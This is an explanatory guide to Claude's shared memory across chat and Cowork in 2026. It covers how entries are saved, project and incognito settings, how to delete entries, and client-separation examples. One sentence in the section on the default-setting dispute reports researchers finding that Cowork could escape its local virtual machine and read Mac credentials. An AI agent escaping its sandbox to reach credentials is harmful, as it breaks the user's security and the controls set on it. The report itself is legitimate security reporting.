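# Claude's shared memory across chat and Cowork: how it works, how to control it and how to check it

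## What the August 2026 update changed and how the memory works

Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, has a memory that stores short texts about a user, such as who their manager is or when a project is due, and makes them available in later conversations so that the user does not have to explain the same things again. This memory worked only in chat, the ordinary conversation mode, until 25 August 2026, when Anthropic extended it to Cowork, an agent that carries out longer tasks. The announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, also presented a list in which users can read, change and delete what Claude has stored, and a new setting for sensitive subjects such as health.

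How much of this a person gets depends on their plan. Anthropic offers a Free plan, the paid individual plans Pro, Max and (by November 2026) Ultra, and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. All of them include memory in chat. As of late November 2026, Cowork is available only on the paid plans, so Free users have memory only in chat.

### Chat, Cowork and the place where a task runs

In chat, a person writes a message and Claude answers it. In Cowork, the person describes a result, such as a budget spreadsheet or a tidy folder of receipts, and can leave while Claude works on it. According to Anthropic's help article *Get started with Claude Cowork* (24 November 2026), Claude first draws up a plan and splits the work into subtasks where that helps. It then runs code in an isolated environment, sometimes doing several parts of the work at once, and delivers the finished files in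 the session. It can use the person's files, calendar, email and other connected services. Most of the work is office work. Anthropic reported in *Claude Cowork is coming to mobile and web* (July 2026) that more than 90% of Cowork use was not for software development.

Cowork tasks use the shared memory only when they run in a cloud session. A cloud session runs on Anthropic's servers. It continues when the user closes the laptop, and the user can open it again from another device. A local session runs on the user's own computer and neither reads the shared memory nor adds to it.

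In a cloud session, Claude does its work in the cloud but can still read folders on a user's computer if the user has connected those folders and the desktop app is open. Someone who asks Cowork to sort the Downloads folder on a laptop may therefore be running a cloud session, with memory, without realizing it.

Anthropic is phasing out local Cowork sessions. In January 2026, Cowork ran only on the user's Mac, inside a virtual machine (a sealed-off simulated computer). The cloud version became the default when it arrived in July, but TechRadar noted in *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* that Anthropic still supported local sessions. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile*, new tasks on the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) have run only in the cloud since 6 October 2026, while tasks already started on a computer stay there until they are done. Anthropic's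 *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, dated 28 November, still describes a switch between cloud and local execution, which does not fully fit with the other page. Most likely, the switch remains only for Team and Enterprise users who still have chat and Cowork as separate modes.

### What memory is not

A language model draws on what it learned in training and on the text it is given, which developers call the context window. A new conversation starts with none of the text from the previous one. Memory carries some text from one conversation to the next, and people easily confuse it with three other things.

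One is the text of the current conversation. Claude can refer back to something the user wrote twenty minutes ago in the same chat without a memory entry, because the message is still in the context window. Since 24 November 2025, Claude has summarised the earlier messages of a chat when the chat nears the window's limit, a step Anthropic calls compaction. If Claude loses a detail from the beginning of a long chat, compaction is a more likely cause than the memory entries, so editing them is unlikely to help.

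Chat search is more similar to memory. It looks up passages in past conversations, usually because the user has asked something like "what did we discuss about the budget?" It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant text and gives it to the model to use in writing its answer. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, a help article that the company has revised several times, gives the rules as of 22 November 2026. Chat search is available only on paid plans. Each search appears as a step in the conversation, and Claude's answer links to the chats it drew on. Chat search has its own switch, "Search and reference chats", separate from the one for memory.

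Chat search looks through the conversations themselves, so it can find a remark that Claude never saved to memory. Memory holds only what Claude wrote down, in Claude's words, and an entry can outlast the conversation it came from. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), published three days after the August announcement, advised readers who want Claude to use less of their history to check two switches.

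Memory is separate from model training, which changes the model that everybody uses. A memory entry belongs to one account and does not change the model. The "Help improve our AI models" setting, under Privacy, controls whether Anthropic may use a person's conversations to improve its models. Pausing memory does not change that setting, and opting out of training does not stop Claude from saving entries.

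### How the memory came about

Anthropic released chat search to Max, Team and Enterprise users in August 2025 and introduced memory a month later in *Bringing memory to teams at work*. Claude would learn a team's processes, client needs and priorities, and keep them in one summary that the user could view and edit. Each project, a workspace with its own files and instructions, had a separate memory. Anthropic also introduced incognito chats, temporary conversations that stay out of both memory and chat history. Anthropic said it was starting with workplaces so that it could test memory before offering it more widely.

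The two functions had similar purposes and appeared a month apart, which confused even close observers. The software developer Simon Willison had just written about the search function when the second one appeared, and he updated his post to call it "a slightly confusing twist". He thought the new function looked much more like the memory in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

The wider release took another six months. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported that Anthropic extended memory to Pro and Max subscribers in October 2025 and that ChatGPT already offered memory functions on its free tier. Free users of Claude got memory in March 2026. Cowork started in January 2026 but didn't get the shared memory for more than seven months. The table follows Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) up to 16 September 2026 and the company's articles after that.

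| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 11 August 2025 | Chat search starts on Max, Team and Enterprise |
| 11 September 2025 | Memory, in the form of a summary, starts on Team; incognito chats start on Free, Pro, Max and Team |
| 18 September 2025 | Memory starts on Enterprise |
| 23 October 2025 | Memory starts on Max, and on Pro over the following two weeks |
| 12 January 2026 | Cowork starts as a research preview for Max users on macOS; Pro follows on 16 January |
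| 2 March 2026 | Memory starts on Free |
| 9 April 2026 | Cowork becomes generally available on macOS and Windows |
| 7 July 2026 | Cowork begins to run in the cloud, on the web and on phones, with Max users first |
| 10 July 2026 | Individual entries replace the daily memory summary |
| 25 August 2026 | Chat and Cowork cloud sessions share one memory; the sensitive topics setting arrives |
| 16 September 2026 | Chat and Cowork begin to merge into one interface on Pro and Max |
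| 6 October 2026 | New Cowork tasks on Pro, Max and Ultra run only in the cloud |
| 23 October 2026 | The merged interface becomes generally available on Enterprise |
| 1 December 2026 | Date for the merged interface to turn on by default for existing Team organisations |

Shared memory depends on Cowork running on Anthropic's servers, which Cowork could not do before 7 July.

### The announcement of 25 August 2026

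The announcement centers on the memory that chat and Cowork now share. When a Cowork task runs in the cloud, Claude can draw on what it has stored from chats, and what comes up in the task is available in chat afterwards. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user plans a conference agenda in chat, and Cowork already has the headcount, city and speakers when it later builds the budget and logistics document. In another, a user explains once how their team defines its metrics, and Cowork applies those definitions in every quarterly review deck from then on.

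From that day, Cowork could use context from months of earlier conversations as soon as a user handed it a task, according to the announcement. That is convenient, but it also gave an agent that can open files and send messages access to things people had said when only chat could use them. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* made this objection on the day of the release. It argued that a system that can act and also carries months of context about its user is "a larger object than either half was". The objection was stronger in August because, as TechRepublic pointed out, users could not keep memory on in chat while shutting Cowork out of it. By 22 November Anthropic had added a way to turn memory off for a single chat or task, but there was still no lasting way to keep the two modes separate.

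The second part is the list of stored topics. Under "Topics" in the settings, users can open, correct or delete each of the short files that contain everything Claude remembers. In Anthropic's example, a company changes its name, the user corrects one file, and later conversations use the new name. The third part is the setting "Include sensitive topics in memory", which is off by default. Turning it on lets Claude store information about subjects such as health, religion or politics, for example a gluten allergy that should shape recipe suggestions.

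Memory was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users. Members of Team and Enterprise organisations had to turn it on, and their administrators decided whether it was available. The rules for these organisations have since changed.

The shared memory does not cover every Claude product. In August, Anthropic told journalists who asked that it did not include Claude Code, the company's tool for programmers, and Anthropic has not announced a change since. Claude Tag, which works inside Slack, and Claude Science have their own memories. Claude Duet, a more proactive agent that Anthropic opened as a research preview in October 2026, both uses the shared memory and adds to it.

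### The change that came in July

Claude began updating its memory during conversations about six weeks before the August update. Anthropic's release notes for 10 July 2026 describe a memory of individual, categorised entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations, in place of the daily summary. Many readers took the change as news in August, when the announcement said that Claude "now adds topics to memory as you chat", where it had previously summarised conversations afterwards. The Next Web called this the change to notice. The release notes for 25 August mention Cowork, the editable list and the sensitive topics setting, but not when Claude saves.

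Two other sources support the earlier date. Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions* reported on 25 August that users had been able to see and edit memories by topic for the previous few weeks. *Anthropic is rethinking how Claude remembers you*, a Techstrong.ai article published before the switch, described a test of a file-based design called "Memory Files" alongside the older single summary, which Anthropic labelled "classic" internally.

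The confusion is understandable, because Anthropic moved users over in stages. The 31 August version of its help article, also titled *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, said that the company had migrated users from the old design and that they had until 9 September to export what the old memory had held. Some people will have first seen the new list in late August, along with the other changes. Even so, Claude may have saved entries as early as 10 July, well before Cowork could read them.

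In the older design, which Anthropic now calls legacy memory, Claude condensed a user's chats outside projects into a single summary and rewrote it every 24 hours. Each project had its own summary. Cowork had no access to any of these summaries. Anthropic described their content as work-related context, whereas its list for the new memory is broader and includes "the people and places in your work and life".

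Legacy memory updated its summary daily, and when a user deleted a chat, its content dropped out of the summary within a day. Individual entries are not tied to their source chats in this way, so users have lost some control over what remains after a deletion. The Next Web argued that saving during a chat removes the pause at the end, when a user might have decided that the exchange was not worth keeping. This matters less than the change to deletion, because legacy memory worked on a daily cycle rather than saving at the end of each chat.

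As of 22 November 2026, a small number of Team and Enterprise organisations still had legacy memory. The quickest way to tell the old and new designs apart is to open the memory settings, which show one continuous summary in the old design and a list of separate topics in the new one.

### One entry from start to finish

Anthropic's standard example is a deadline. A user with memory on is talking to Claude in an ordinary chat and mentions, perhaps while asking for help with an email, that a project deadline has moved to September. The user gives no instruction to save this. Claude judges that the fact is worth keeping and writes it into memory while the chat is still going on. (A user who does not want to rely on that judgement can say "remember this", and Claude will save the point directly.)

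The fact is now in both the text of the chat, where chat search can find it, and a memory entry, which the user can open under "Topics". If the chat took place inside a project, the entry goes into that project's memory and follows slightly different rules.

Next, the user opens a new conversation and asks for a list of the coming month's priorities. Claude can use the September date even though the user hasn't mentioned it in this conversation. Anthropic's example ends here, but the sharing rule also covers Cowork tasks in the cloud. If the user asks for a project status report with a timeline in such a task, Claude can use the same entry to set up the timeline for September. In a local session, Claude would not have the entry, and the user would have to supply the date again.

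Memory also carries from Cowork to chat. If the user tells Cowork while it is working on the report that the client has asked for another two weeks, Claude can save that too, and the next chat starts from the later date. Anthropic describes this in broad terms: "what comes up in Cowork carries back to chat". Cowork reads emails, documents and web pages as it works, so what comes up in a task can include much more than what the user typed.

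Anthropic promises only that a change will take effect from the next conversation. Conversations that are already open may not pick it up, and a Cowork task that started before the deadline moved may well finish with the old date. For long or scheduled tasks, it helps to state a recent change in the task itself.

Under legacy memory, the same remark could take up to a day to have any effect. If the user mentioned the new deadline on Monday morning, shortly after the summary had been rewritten, a chat that afternoon might still give August as the due date. The user could avoid the delay only by explicitly telling Claude to remember something, which made Claude update the summary at once, in time for the next conversation. The improvement since July is therefore in how quickly Claude picks up things people mention in passing. But a mistaken or joking remark can now reach the next conversation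 just as quickly.

| | Legacy memory | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One summary, plus one for each project | Separate short texts, one per topic |
| When Claude updates it | Every 24 hours, or at once on request | During the conversation |
| Use in Cowork | None | Cloud sessions only, since 25 August 2026 |
| After the user deletes a chat | Its content leaves the summary | Entries from it remain until the user deletes them |

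### What is known about the machinery

Anthropic has published an outline of the memory system but few details. The memory consists of short files, each covering one topic, which Claude reads and updates during a conversation. Anthropic says Claude keeps everyday information such as the user's role, preferences in communication and coding style, and ongoing projects. It says Claude never keeps certain other information, such as government ID numbers and criminal history. Anthropic also says it applies safeguards to memory and evaluates it, but gives no results.

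Anthropic has not explained how Claude decides which remarks deserve an entry. A list of categories does not settle this, since nearly every conversation about work mentions a project. Anthropic also has not described what happens when a new remark contradicts an old entry. In the deadline example, Claude would presumably replace August with September, but if two entries mention the project, it might update only one of them.

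The other large gap is how entries get from the list into a conversation. Claude might receive all of them at the start, receive a short index and open individual files when they seem relevant, or search the files only when a question calls for it. Anthropic's wording doesn't settle this. That Claude "starts from what it already knows about you" suggests text that is there from the first message, while the release notes describe entries that Claude reads during conversations. The difference matters to users. If Claude always sees every entry, one about a hobby can affect an answer about a contract. If Claude selects entries, it can leave out a correct one that the answer needed. The list under "Topics" shows only what Claude has stored, so users can't tell from it which entries Claude used.

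Anthropic's developer products show how such a design can work, but they are separate systems, and the memory in chat and Cowork may work differently. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Memory tool* describes a directory of files that Claude can create, read, update and delete through the developer's own application. Claude records what it learns and rereads a file only when it needs it, which leaves more of the context window for the current task. According to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions*, Claude Code keeps a folder for each project, loads the first 200 lines of the folder's index file into every new session, and stores further material in topic files. Managed Agents, which developers run on Anthropic's infrastructure, also have file-based memory. Techzine's *Anthropic adds memory to Claude Managed Agents* reported that developers can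 export those files and manage them through an API.

All three developer products keep memory as readable text that someone can inspect and correct, and users of chat and Cowork can do the same with the list under "Topics". The developer products differ in how much of this text Claude sees at the start. How much of the shared memory Claude sees at the start remains unknown.

### Chat and Cowork become one interface

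On 16 September 2026, three weeks after joining the two memories, Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* that it was beginning to join the products too, so users would no longer have to choose a mode before they start. Every conversation begins as a chat, and a simple question gets a quick answer. When a task requires code or work with files, Claude continues the same conversation in a cloud session. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, described the change as part of a wider trend towards a single app for everything, and reported that OpenAI was planning to combine ChatGPT and its coding agent in a similar way. Claude Code remained a separate product.

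The merger makes the August change harder to notice and harder to avoid. When there were two modes, users could see that information was passing from one to the other. In the merged interface, a conversation turns into an agent's task without a change of window, and both use the same memory. The exception for local sessions also no longer applies, because the new interface has no option to run a task locally. Anthropic refers people who want new tasks to run only on their own computer to Claude Code, which does not use the shared memory.

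Memory is separate from the working environment of such a session. According to Anthropic's *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience for your Team*, each chat that needs a virtual machine gets its own. The machine stops after a few idle minutes and expires 30 days after its creation. Files that Claude delivers to the user remain available, but its other working files are lost when the session ends. A user who wants to keep a half-finished calculation has to ask for the file, because a memory entry may record that the calculation exists but will not contain it.

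At the end of November 2026, the merged interface was still rolling out to Pro, Max and Ultra users. Nolan had reported in September that Free users would get it later, and Anthropic's help pages did not yet list them in November. The interface has been generally available on Enterprise plans since 23 October, as Anthropic announced in *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026), and administrators control access by role.

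Anthropic scheduled the merged interface to turn on by default for existing Team organisations on 1 December 2026, unless an owner (the administrator of the organisation's account) has chosen to keep it off or has disabled code execution in the cloud. New Team organisations start with it on. On 1 February 2027, Anthropic plans to retire the separate chat and Cowork modes for Team plans and move the remaining users over automatically. Neither date applies to organisations with zero data retention, for which the merged interface is not yet available.

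## Choosing where memory applies

When memory is on, Claude can use something a person mentions in one chat in any later chat or cloud task on the same account. Users can limit this for the whole account, a project or a single conversation, but these settings do not all block the same things. For example, Claude can still search old chats when memory is paused, but not in an individual chat where the user has turned memory off. The table gives the rules as of late November 2026 and assumes that chat search is available and switched on.

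| Choice | Reads memory | Writes memory | Can search past chats | Stays in chat history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory on, chat outside projects | Yes, including entries from projects that share theirs | Yes, to account memory | Yes, chats outside projects | Yes |
| Memory paused | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Project with "Use account memory" off | Project memory only | Project memory only | Only chats in the same project | Yes |
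| One chat or task with memory off | No | No | No, though other chats can find this one | Yes |
| Incognito chat | No | No | Anthropic does not say | No |
| Local Cowork session | No shared memory | No shared memory | Anthropic does not say | Yes, on that computer |
| Separate account | Only that account's | Only that account's | Only that account's | Yes, in that account |

### The whole account

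Memory is on by default for individual users. They can turn it off by switching off "Generate memory from chats" in Settings > Your Claude (Settings > Memory in the older layout), then choosing either to pause memory or to reset it, which permanently deletes everything. During a pause, Claude does not use existing entries or write new ones, and Anthropic says it will not later add memories from what the user said during that time. A pause suits temporary work, such as two weeks on a confidential bid.

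Pausing memory does not affect chat search, so someone who pauses it and then asks about last year's trip to Lisbon may still get an answer drawn from an old chat. When a pause ends, according to Anthropic, "both your memory and sensitive topics memory will be on." Taken literally, this means sensitive topics memory would turn on even for someone who had never allowed it. Anthropic probably means people who had it on before, but users may want to check the switch.

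The effect of a pause on projects is less certain. Anthropic's description covers memory in general, which should include project memory, but when an owner turns memory off for an organisation, some projects still use their own memory. To be sure that a conversation in a project runs without any memory, a user can leave the account switch on and turn memory off for that chat, which Anthropic says also covers the project's memory.

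### One chat or task

The switch for a single conversation is in the "+" menu next to the message box, under "Memory". Users can set it only before they send the first message, because Claude fixes the setting when the chat or task starts. On the web and in the desktop app, a crossed-out icon then appears beside the title if memory is off. On a phone, the switch stays in the menu, but users can no longer change it. To have a voice conversation without memory, users have to turn memory off before starting voice mode.

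This is awkward for conversations that change direction. If a chat begins with a recipe and moves on to a friend's divorce, memory stays on throughout, and the user can only move to a new chat and delete what Claude has already saved. The opposite case is less serious, because if a useful fact comes up in a chat without memory, the user can repeat it in one with memory.

The switch stops Claude from both reading memory and adding to it. No setting lets Claude use what it remembers about someone's writing style while keeping the subject of the chat out of memory. The chat still stays in the history, and Anthropic says Claude can find it later when it searches from another chat. Users can prevent this by turning off chat search or using an incognito chat.

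### Incognito chats

The ghost icon in the upper right corner of a new chat opens an incognito chat on every plan, including Free. According to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*, chat search skips these conversations and Anthropic does not use them for training. Users cannot reopen an incognito chat or turn it into an ordinary chat once they close it, so they have to copy anything they want to keep before closing it.

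Incognito chats are not available inside projects, and in the merged interface Claude cannot create files or run code in an incognito chat. Someone who wants Claude to build a spreadsheet without adding to memory therefore has to turn memory off and use an ordinary chat, which stays in the history.

Claude cannot read memory in an incognito chat, but it can still see the user's profile settings, including personal preferences and custom styles. If a user has written "I am a family lawyer in Leeds" in their preferences, Claude can see that. Anthropic keeps incognito chats for 30 days by default. On Team and Enterprise plans, owners can export them, so an incognito chat on a work account is not private from the employer.

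### Local sessions and separate accounts

Tasks run in local Cowork sessions stay separate from the shared memory, but few people can still choose this option now that Anthropic is phasing it out.

A second account gives the most complete separation, because accounts don't share memory entries, past chats or profile preferences. It may require a second paid subscription, however, since a Free account has neither Cowork nor chat search. The separation also depends on what the user connects, because Claude can find the same emails from either account if both can read the same mailbox.

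### How project memory changed

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic still described each project's memory as "separate from other projects or non-project chats". By 22 November, a project and the chats outside it shared memory in both directions unless the user turned off "Use account memory" under Memory on the project's page.

| From → to | 31 August 2026 | 22 November 2026, by default | 22 November 2026, "Use account memory" off |
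|---|---|---|---|
| Account memory → project | No | Yes | No |
| Project memory → chats outside projects | No | Yes | No |
| One project's memory → another project | No | No | No |

With the new default, a person who has explained in an ordinary chat how they like their memos written no longer has to repeat this in every project. But it reverses what many users will have expected of projects, which had kept separate memories from the start. Anthropic's release notes up to 12 November mention neither this change nor the new switch for single chats, so the exact dates are unknown. Anyone who set up a project before the autumn to keep something separate should check the setting on its page. Anthropic does not say whether entries from before the change are now available outside their project, and it mentions no exception for them.

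Claude does not read one project's memory while working in another, but under the default, information can still pass between projects through account memory. Suppose Claude saves a client's planned price rise in project A, and the user then asks in an ordinary chat for an overview of the month's work. Claude can use the project A entry in its answer. If it also saves a note about the overview, that note goes into account memory, which project B uses. The published rules allow this, but whether the price rise reaches project B depends on what Claude decides to save.

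As of 23 November, Anthropic's *Organize your tasks with projects in Claude Cowork* presents the "Use account memory" switch as the way to keep a project's memory "fully separate". This implies that the switch can also stop memories from leaving the project, although its name suggests that it only controls what the project can read. Users can check by turning the switch off, asking Claude in the project to remember an invented code name, and then asking about it in a new chat outside the project. Chat search from there does not reach conversations inside projects, so if Claude knows the name, it must have come from memory.

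In July 2026, Anthropic's *Organize work with projects* described Cowork projects as existing only on the user's computer, with their own memory there. The desktop app now moves projects that users created from a local folder into their Claude account. This happens automatically on individual plans, and on Team and Enterprise once a member has the merged interface. The folders and files stay where they are, but if memory is on for the account, a copy of the project's memory moves too. Anthropic mentions no special setting for these projects. If the usual default applies, notes that Claude once kept only on the computer become available in ordinary chats.

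### The dispute over the default

Anthropic argues that shared memory should be on by default so that people don't have to explain the same things twice. In its August announcement, it promised "less re-explaining and more picking up where you left off". Vonk (2026) describes the problem as a user in *One memory for chat and Cowork*. Every time he gave Cowork a task, he had to explain again how he worked, which two brands to keep apart and why Dutch text has a different rhythm from English, although he had already covered all this in chat. He wanted Claude to remember these things everywhere, including his rule about keeping things separate. But he also saw a drawback: "what you say once now travels into work you never read".

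One of critics' two main objections in August was that individuals got memory without choosing it, while members of Team and Enterprise organisations had to turn it on themselves. The Next Web thought this split was deliberate and said it left the decision for companies to their compliance teams. A freelancer on a Pro plan has no such team, yet may have promised clients the same confidentiality as a large firm. The Next Web also noted that the context an assistant has stored makes it harder to switch to a rival, which gives Anthropic a commercial reason to prefer this default. Users can export their memory, which weakens that point somewhat, though Anthropic still calls the export experimental.

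TechRepublic raised the other objection, that users could not keep memory on in chat and off in Cowork. To support its concern about an agent with memory, The Next Web cited researchers' finding in July that Cowork could escape its local virtual machine and read credentials on a Mac. That is a good reason to worry about what Cowork can access, but it has little bearing on the shared memory, which local sessions do not use. TechRepublic's objection is stronger without this evidence. A person may be happy for Claude to recall a family quarrel when they ask for advice, but not want the same entry available to an agent that is drafting emails to colleagues.

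Some people worry more about memory's relevance than about privacy. In *Claude’s memory is like the movie “Memento”, and that’s a good thing*, Gonzalez (2026) describes a friend who asked in July whether he could have memory in each project and nowhere else. The friend did not want a machine to remind him of something he had written years earlier in a completely different context. In November, the closest he could get was to work only in projects with "Use account memory" off, because chats outside projects would still add to account memory.

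The switch for single tasks only partly answers the second objection. It lets a user run one sensitive Cowork task without memory, which in August required pausing memory for the whole account or running the task locally. But the user has to remember to use it every time. It also works badly with the merged interface, where the user must decide about memory before sending the first message, possibly before they know that the chat will turn into a task.

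For a more lasting solution, a user can create a project for agent work, turn off "Use account memory" there and start every Cowork task inside it. Claude then uses only what it has learned in that project, while ordinary chats keep using account memory. The user has to remember to start each task in the project, and a chat outside it can still become a task.

The new settings don't address the first objection, since memory is still on by default for individuals. Neither the announcement nor the August criticism includes figures on how often shared context saves time or causes trouble. The default probably suits someone who uses Claude for one job and has little to keep separate. People who have several clients, or who use the same account for work and private life, have to weigh the time saved against the work of setting up and checking projects.

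### Which other products share the memory

Apart from chat and Cowork, Claude Duet is the Anthropic product most closely tied to the shared memory. Duet handles a person's inbox, calendar and follow-ups and sends messages when something needs attention. According to Anthropic's *Claude Duet*, the user's memory, skills and apps are available from the first message, "all in one thread". This is a drawback for someone who wants to keep contexts apart, because work and private matters share the same thread. The "Search and reference chats" switch also controls whether Duet can search past chats, so a user can prevent this without turning memory off.

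Cowork also runs inside Claude's Chrome extension. Following a report in Engadget, The Next Web reported in August that conversations in the browser's side panel were now part of a user's Claude history. Anthropic's memory article does not mention the extension by name, but a cloud task that starts there presumably follows the same rules as any other.

Claude Tag's memory belongs to the Slack channel rather than to a person. According to Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers*, what Claude learns in a public channel is available across the whole Slack workspace. In a private channel, Claude can read the workspace memory but saves new facts only to that channel's store. If the team later makes the channel public, Claude stops reading the old private store in new sessions. Anyone in a channel can read and change its memory. A user's settings for chat and Cowork don't affect Claude Tag's memory,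 so using incognito chats does not stop Claude from remembering what the same person says in Slack.

Claude Science stores its memory in a database on the user's computer. Anthropic does not receive a synced copy, but any fact Claude recalls in a session goes to Anthropic as part of the conversation. The user chooses during setup whether memory is on and can turn it off for a single session. Facts saved on one computer are not available on another.

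The shared memory does not cover Claude Code. As of 23 November, Anthropic planned to bring projects to Claude Code but had not said whether the shared memory would come with them.

### Chats that use bank accounts

One exclusion from memory is automatic. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic began rolling out Personal Finance, a beta for Pro, Max and Ultra users in the United States. Users can link their bank and card accounts to Claude through Plaid, a service that connects apps to banks. Anthropic's *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) says that Claude has read-only access and can see balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions.

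Anthropic has designed Claude to save nothing from a chat to memory, and not to search that chat later, once it has used linked accounts there. Claude may already have saved details from earlier in the chat, such as a planned house purchase the user mentioned ten minutes before asking about their balance. The ordinary memory rules also apply when a user types "I can put aside $400 a month" into a chat where Claude hasn't used linked accounts.

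Anthropic's list of what Claude doesn't remember doesn't include connected mailboxes or calendars, so a Cowork task that reads a user's email can add to memory unless the user has turned memory off for that task.

### Example: two clients and a private life

A consultant on the Pro plan advises a bakery chain and a supermarket chain that compete for the same shop sites. She also uses Claude for private matters, such as an upcoming house move. She wants three contexts, with Claude remembering things within each.

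If she creates one project for each client and leaves the settings alone, the contexts are only partly separate. Suppose she mentions in the bakery project that the chain will close six shops. Claude can use that fact in a private chat about her move. It cannot read the bakery project's memory while working for the supermarket, but the fact could still get there through account memory, by the two-step path described above. The following setup closes those routes:

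1. She creates a project for each client and turns off "Use account memory" on both project pages before starting work there.
2. She puts her working rules, such as short emails and British spelling, into each project's instructions, because Claude will no longer see the preferences stored in her account memory.
3. She leaves memory on for the account and uses chats outside projects only for private matters.
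4. She reads through the existing account entries and removes any client facts that Claude saved earlier.
5. She gives each project only the folders and links that belong to that client.

Most of the remaining risk comes from starting a conversation in the wrong place. If she asks a quick question about a bakery lease in an ordinary chat on her phone, Claude can save it to account memory, and the chat becomes searchable from her private chats. This mixes client work with her private life, but the new entry would not be available in either client project. For a one-off question from a third client, she can use an incognito chat if she does not need a file. That chat is not saved to memory or searchable from her private chats.

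Connected services are a bigger gap. If Claude can read her whole mailbox while working on a task for the supermarket, it can come across the bakery's emails and may save what it finds to the supermarket project's memory. Turning off "Use account memory" does not prevent this. She would have to disconnect the mailbox for such tasks or give each client a separate one. Linking one client's project to the other's as a source would also let material pass from one to the other.

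Duet would also undo some of the separation. If she uses it to follow up with both clients, their business will be in one thread, and Duet can add it to the account memory that her private chats use. She should also keep client names out of her profile preferences, because those apply even in incognito chats.

This setup is enough to keep Claude from bringing up one client's affairs in work for the other. It may not satisfy a contract that requires her to keep a client's data in a separate system, because both projects belong to one account. In that case she needs a second account, which she should connect only to that client's files and mail. If she wants to use Cowork there, the second account needs its own subscription.

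## Reading, correcting, moving and deleting entries

Pausing memory or closing off a project limits what Claude can do with the entries but doesn't correct any that are wrong. Users can correct an entry in the settings or by asking Claude in a conversation.

### Reviewing the entries

These are the steps as of 22 November 2026:

1. Open Settings > Your Claude and select "Manage" next to "Your memory". In the older layout, go to Settings > Memory.
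2. Select each topic and read all of it, because one entry can contain several facts.
3. Use the edit icon to correct the entry, or select "Delete" to remove it.
4. Open each active project and check the Memory section on its page. Anthropic says that "Topics" lists everything Claude remembers, but not whether this includes project memory.
5. Start a new conversation before doing any work that depends on a correction.

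Users can also ask Claude to edit entries, either in the memory settings box labelled "Tell Claude what to change or remove" or in an ordinary chat, with a request such as "forget that I work on Fridays". A correction made in the list applies to every conversation from then on, while a request made in chat applies from the next conversation.

Deleting entries from the list is better than asking Claude in chat to forget them. A chat request has to name what Claude should forget, and that message stays in the chat history, where chat search can find it. Claude also has to work out which entries the user means, so it is worth checking the list after a chat request.

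Outdated facts, such as a former job title or a manager who has left, are the easiest errors to spot. Editing them usually works better than deleting them, because a deletion leaves Claude without the current fact, and chat search could bring back the old one from a past conversation. If a fact will expire, the user can add a date, as in "reports to Dana as of November 2026".

Wrong guesses are harder to notice because they sound plausible. Suppose a woman asks for a marathon training plan for her brother, and Claude records that she is training for a marathon herself. Her later questions about meals or holidays could then get answers meant for a runner. Claude can also mistake a one-off request for a standing rule, for example by recording "keep it short", said about one email, as a general preference for short answers.

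Entries about other people are also worth checking, since those people can't see or correct them. A note that a colleague likes written feedback helps Claude draft emails, but a note that the colleague is looking for another job is rarely useful and could appear in a document that their manager reads.

### What each kind of deletion removes

Under legacy memory, deleting a conversation was enough to make Claude forget it. Now the user also has to delete the entries separately.

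KIberblick's *Claudes Gedächtnis* (2026), published in German the day after the August announcement, pointed out that this rule appeared only in Anthropic's help pages, not in the announcement. People who realise they have shared too much in a chat tend to delete the chat and assume that solves the problem. The article's examples of what could remain in memory include a client's name, the amount of a quote and an unannounced staff change.

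There are reasons to keep memory entries when a chat is deleted. Many people delete chats only to tidy up and would not expect Claude to forget their working hours as a result. An entry may also draw on several conversations. Claude could serve both these people and those who want the entries gone by offering to delete related entries along with a chat, but Anthropic's *Delete or rename a conversation* mentions no such option.

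| Action | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | The conversation | Entries that Claude saved from it |
| Delete an entry | That entry | The conversations it came from, which chat search can still find |
| Pause memory | Nothing | All entries, which Claude does not use during the pause |
| Reset memory | All entries, including project memories | Conversations, projects and files |
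| Archive a project | Nothing | The project and everything in it |
| Delete a project | The project and its memory | Related entries in account memory and in other projects |

In August, Anthropic said that users could delete individual entries "at any time", but under the November rule, they can do so only while memory is on. Someone who pauses memory because of a bad entry therefore has to turn it back on to delete the entry.

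Resetting is permanent, so users should first copy anything they want to keep. It is excessive for a single wrong entry and better suited to starting again. Resetting doesn't delete old conversations, so if chat search brings a passage from one into a new chat, Claude might save the same information again.

Claude also removes some entries without a separate request. Turning off the sensitive topics setting deletes sensitive entries, and an employer's retention period can delete entries that haven't been updated within that period.

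### Example: removing a finished project

An event planner on the Pro plan has finished a product launch for a client and wants every trace of it gone from Claude. She used a project, a few ordinary chats and several Cowork tasks. She could proceed as follows:

1. She saves copies of anything she still needs, such as invoices.
2. In a new chat outside the project, she asks Claude to find past conversations about the client. Claude's answer links to the chats it used and gives her the option to delete them. She has to leave memory on in this chat for the search to work.
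3. Under "Chats and tasks", she selects and deletes any remaining conversations about the launch. She also deletes the chats inside the project, which a search from outside does not reach.
4. She deletes the project, and its memory goes with it. If she has archived the project, she must unarchive it first.
5. She looks through the Artifacts tab for the launch deck and other documents.
6. She goes through "Topics" and the memory of her other projects. She deletes entries about the launch and edits those that mention it in passing.
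7. She deletes the search chat from step 2, then checks "Topics" again in case Claude saved something from it.
8. She removes the launch folder from her computer, along with the history of any old local Cowork sessions.

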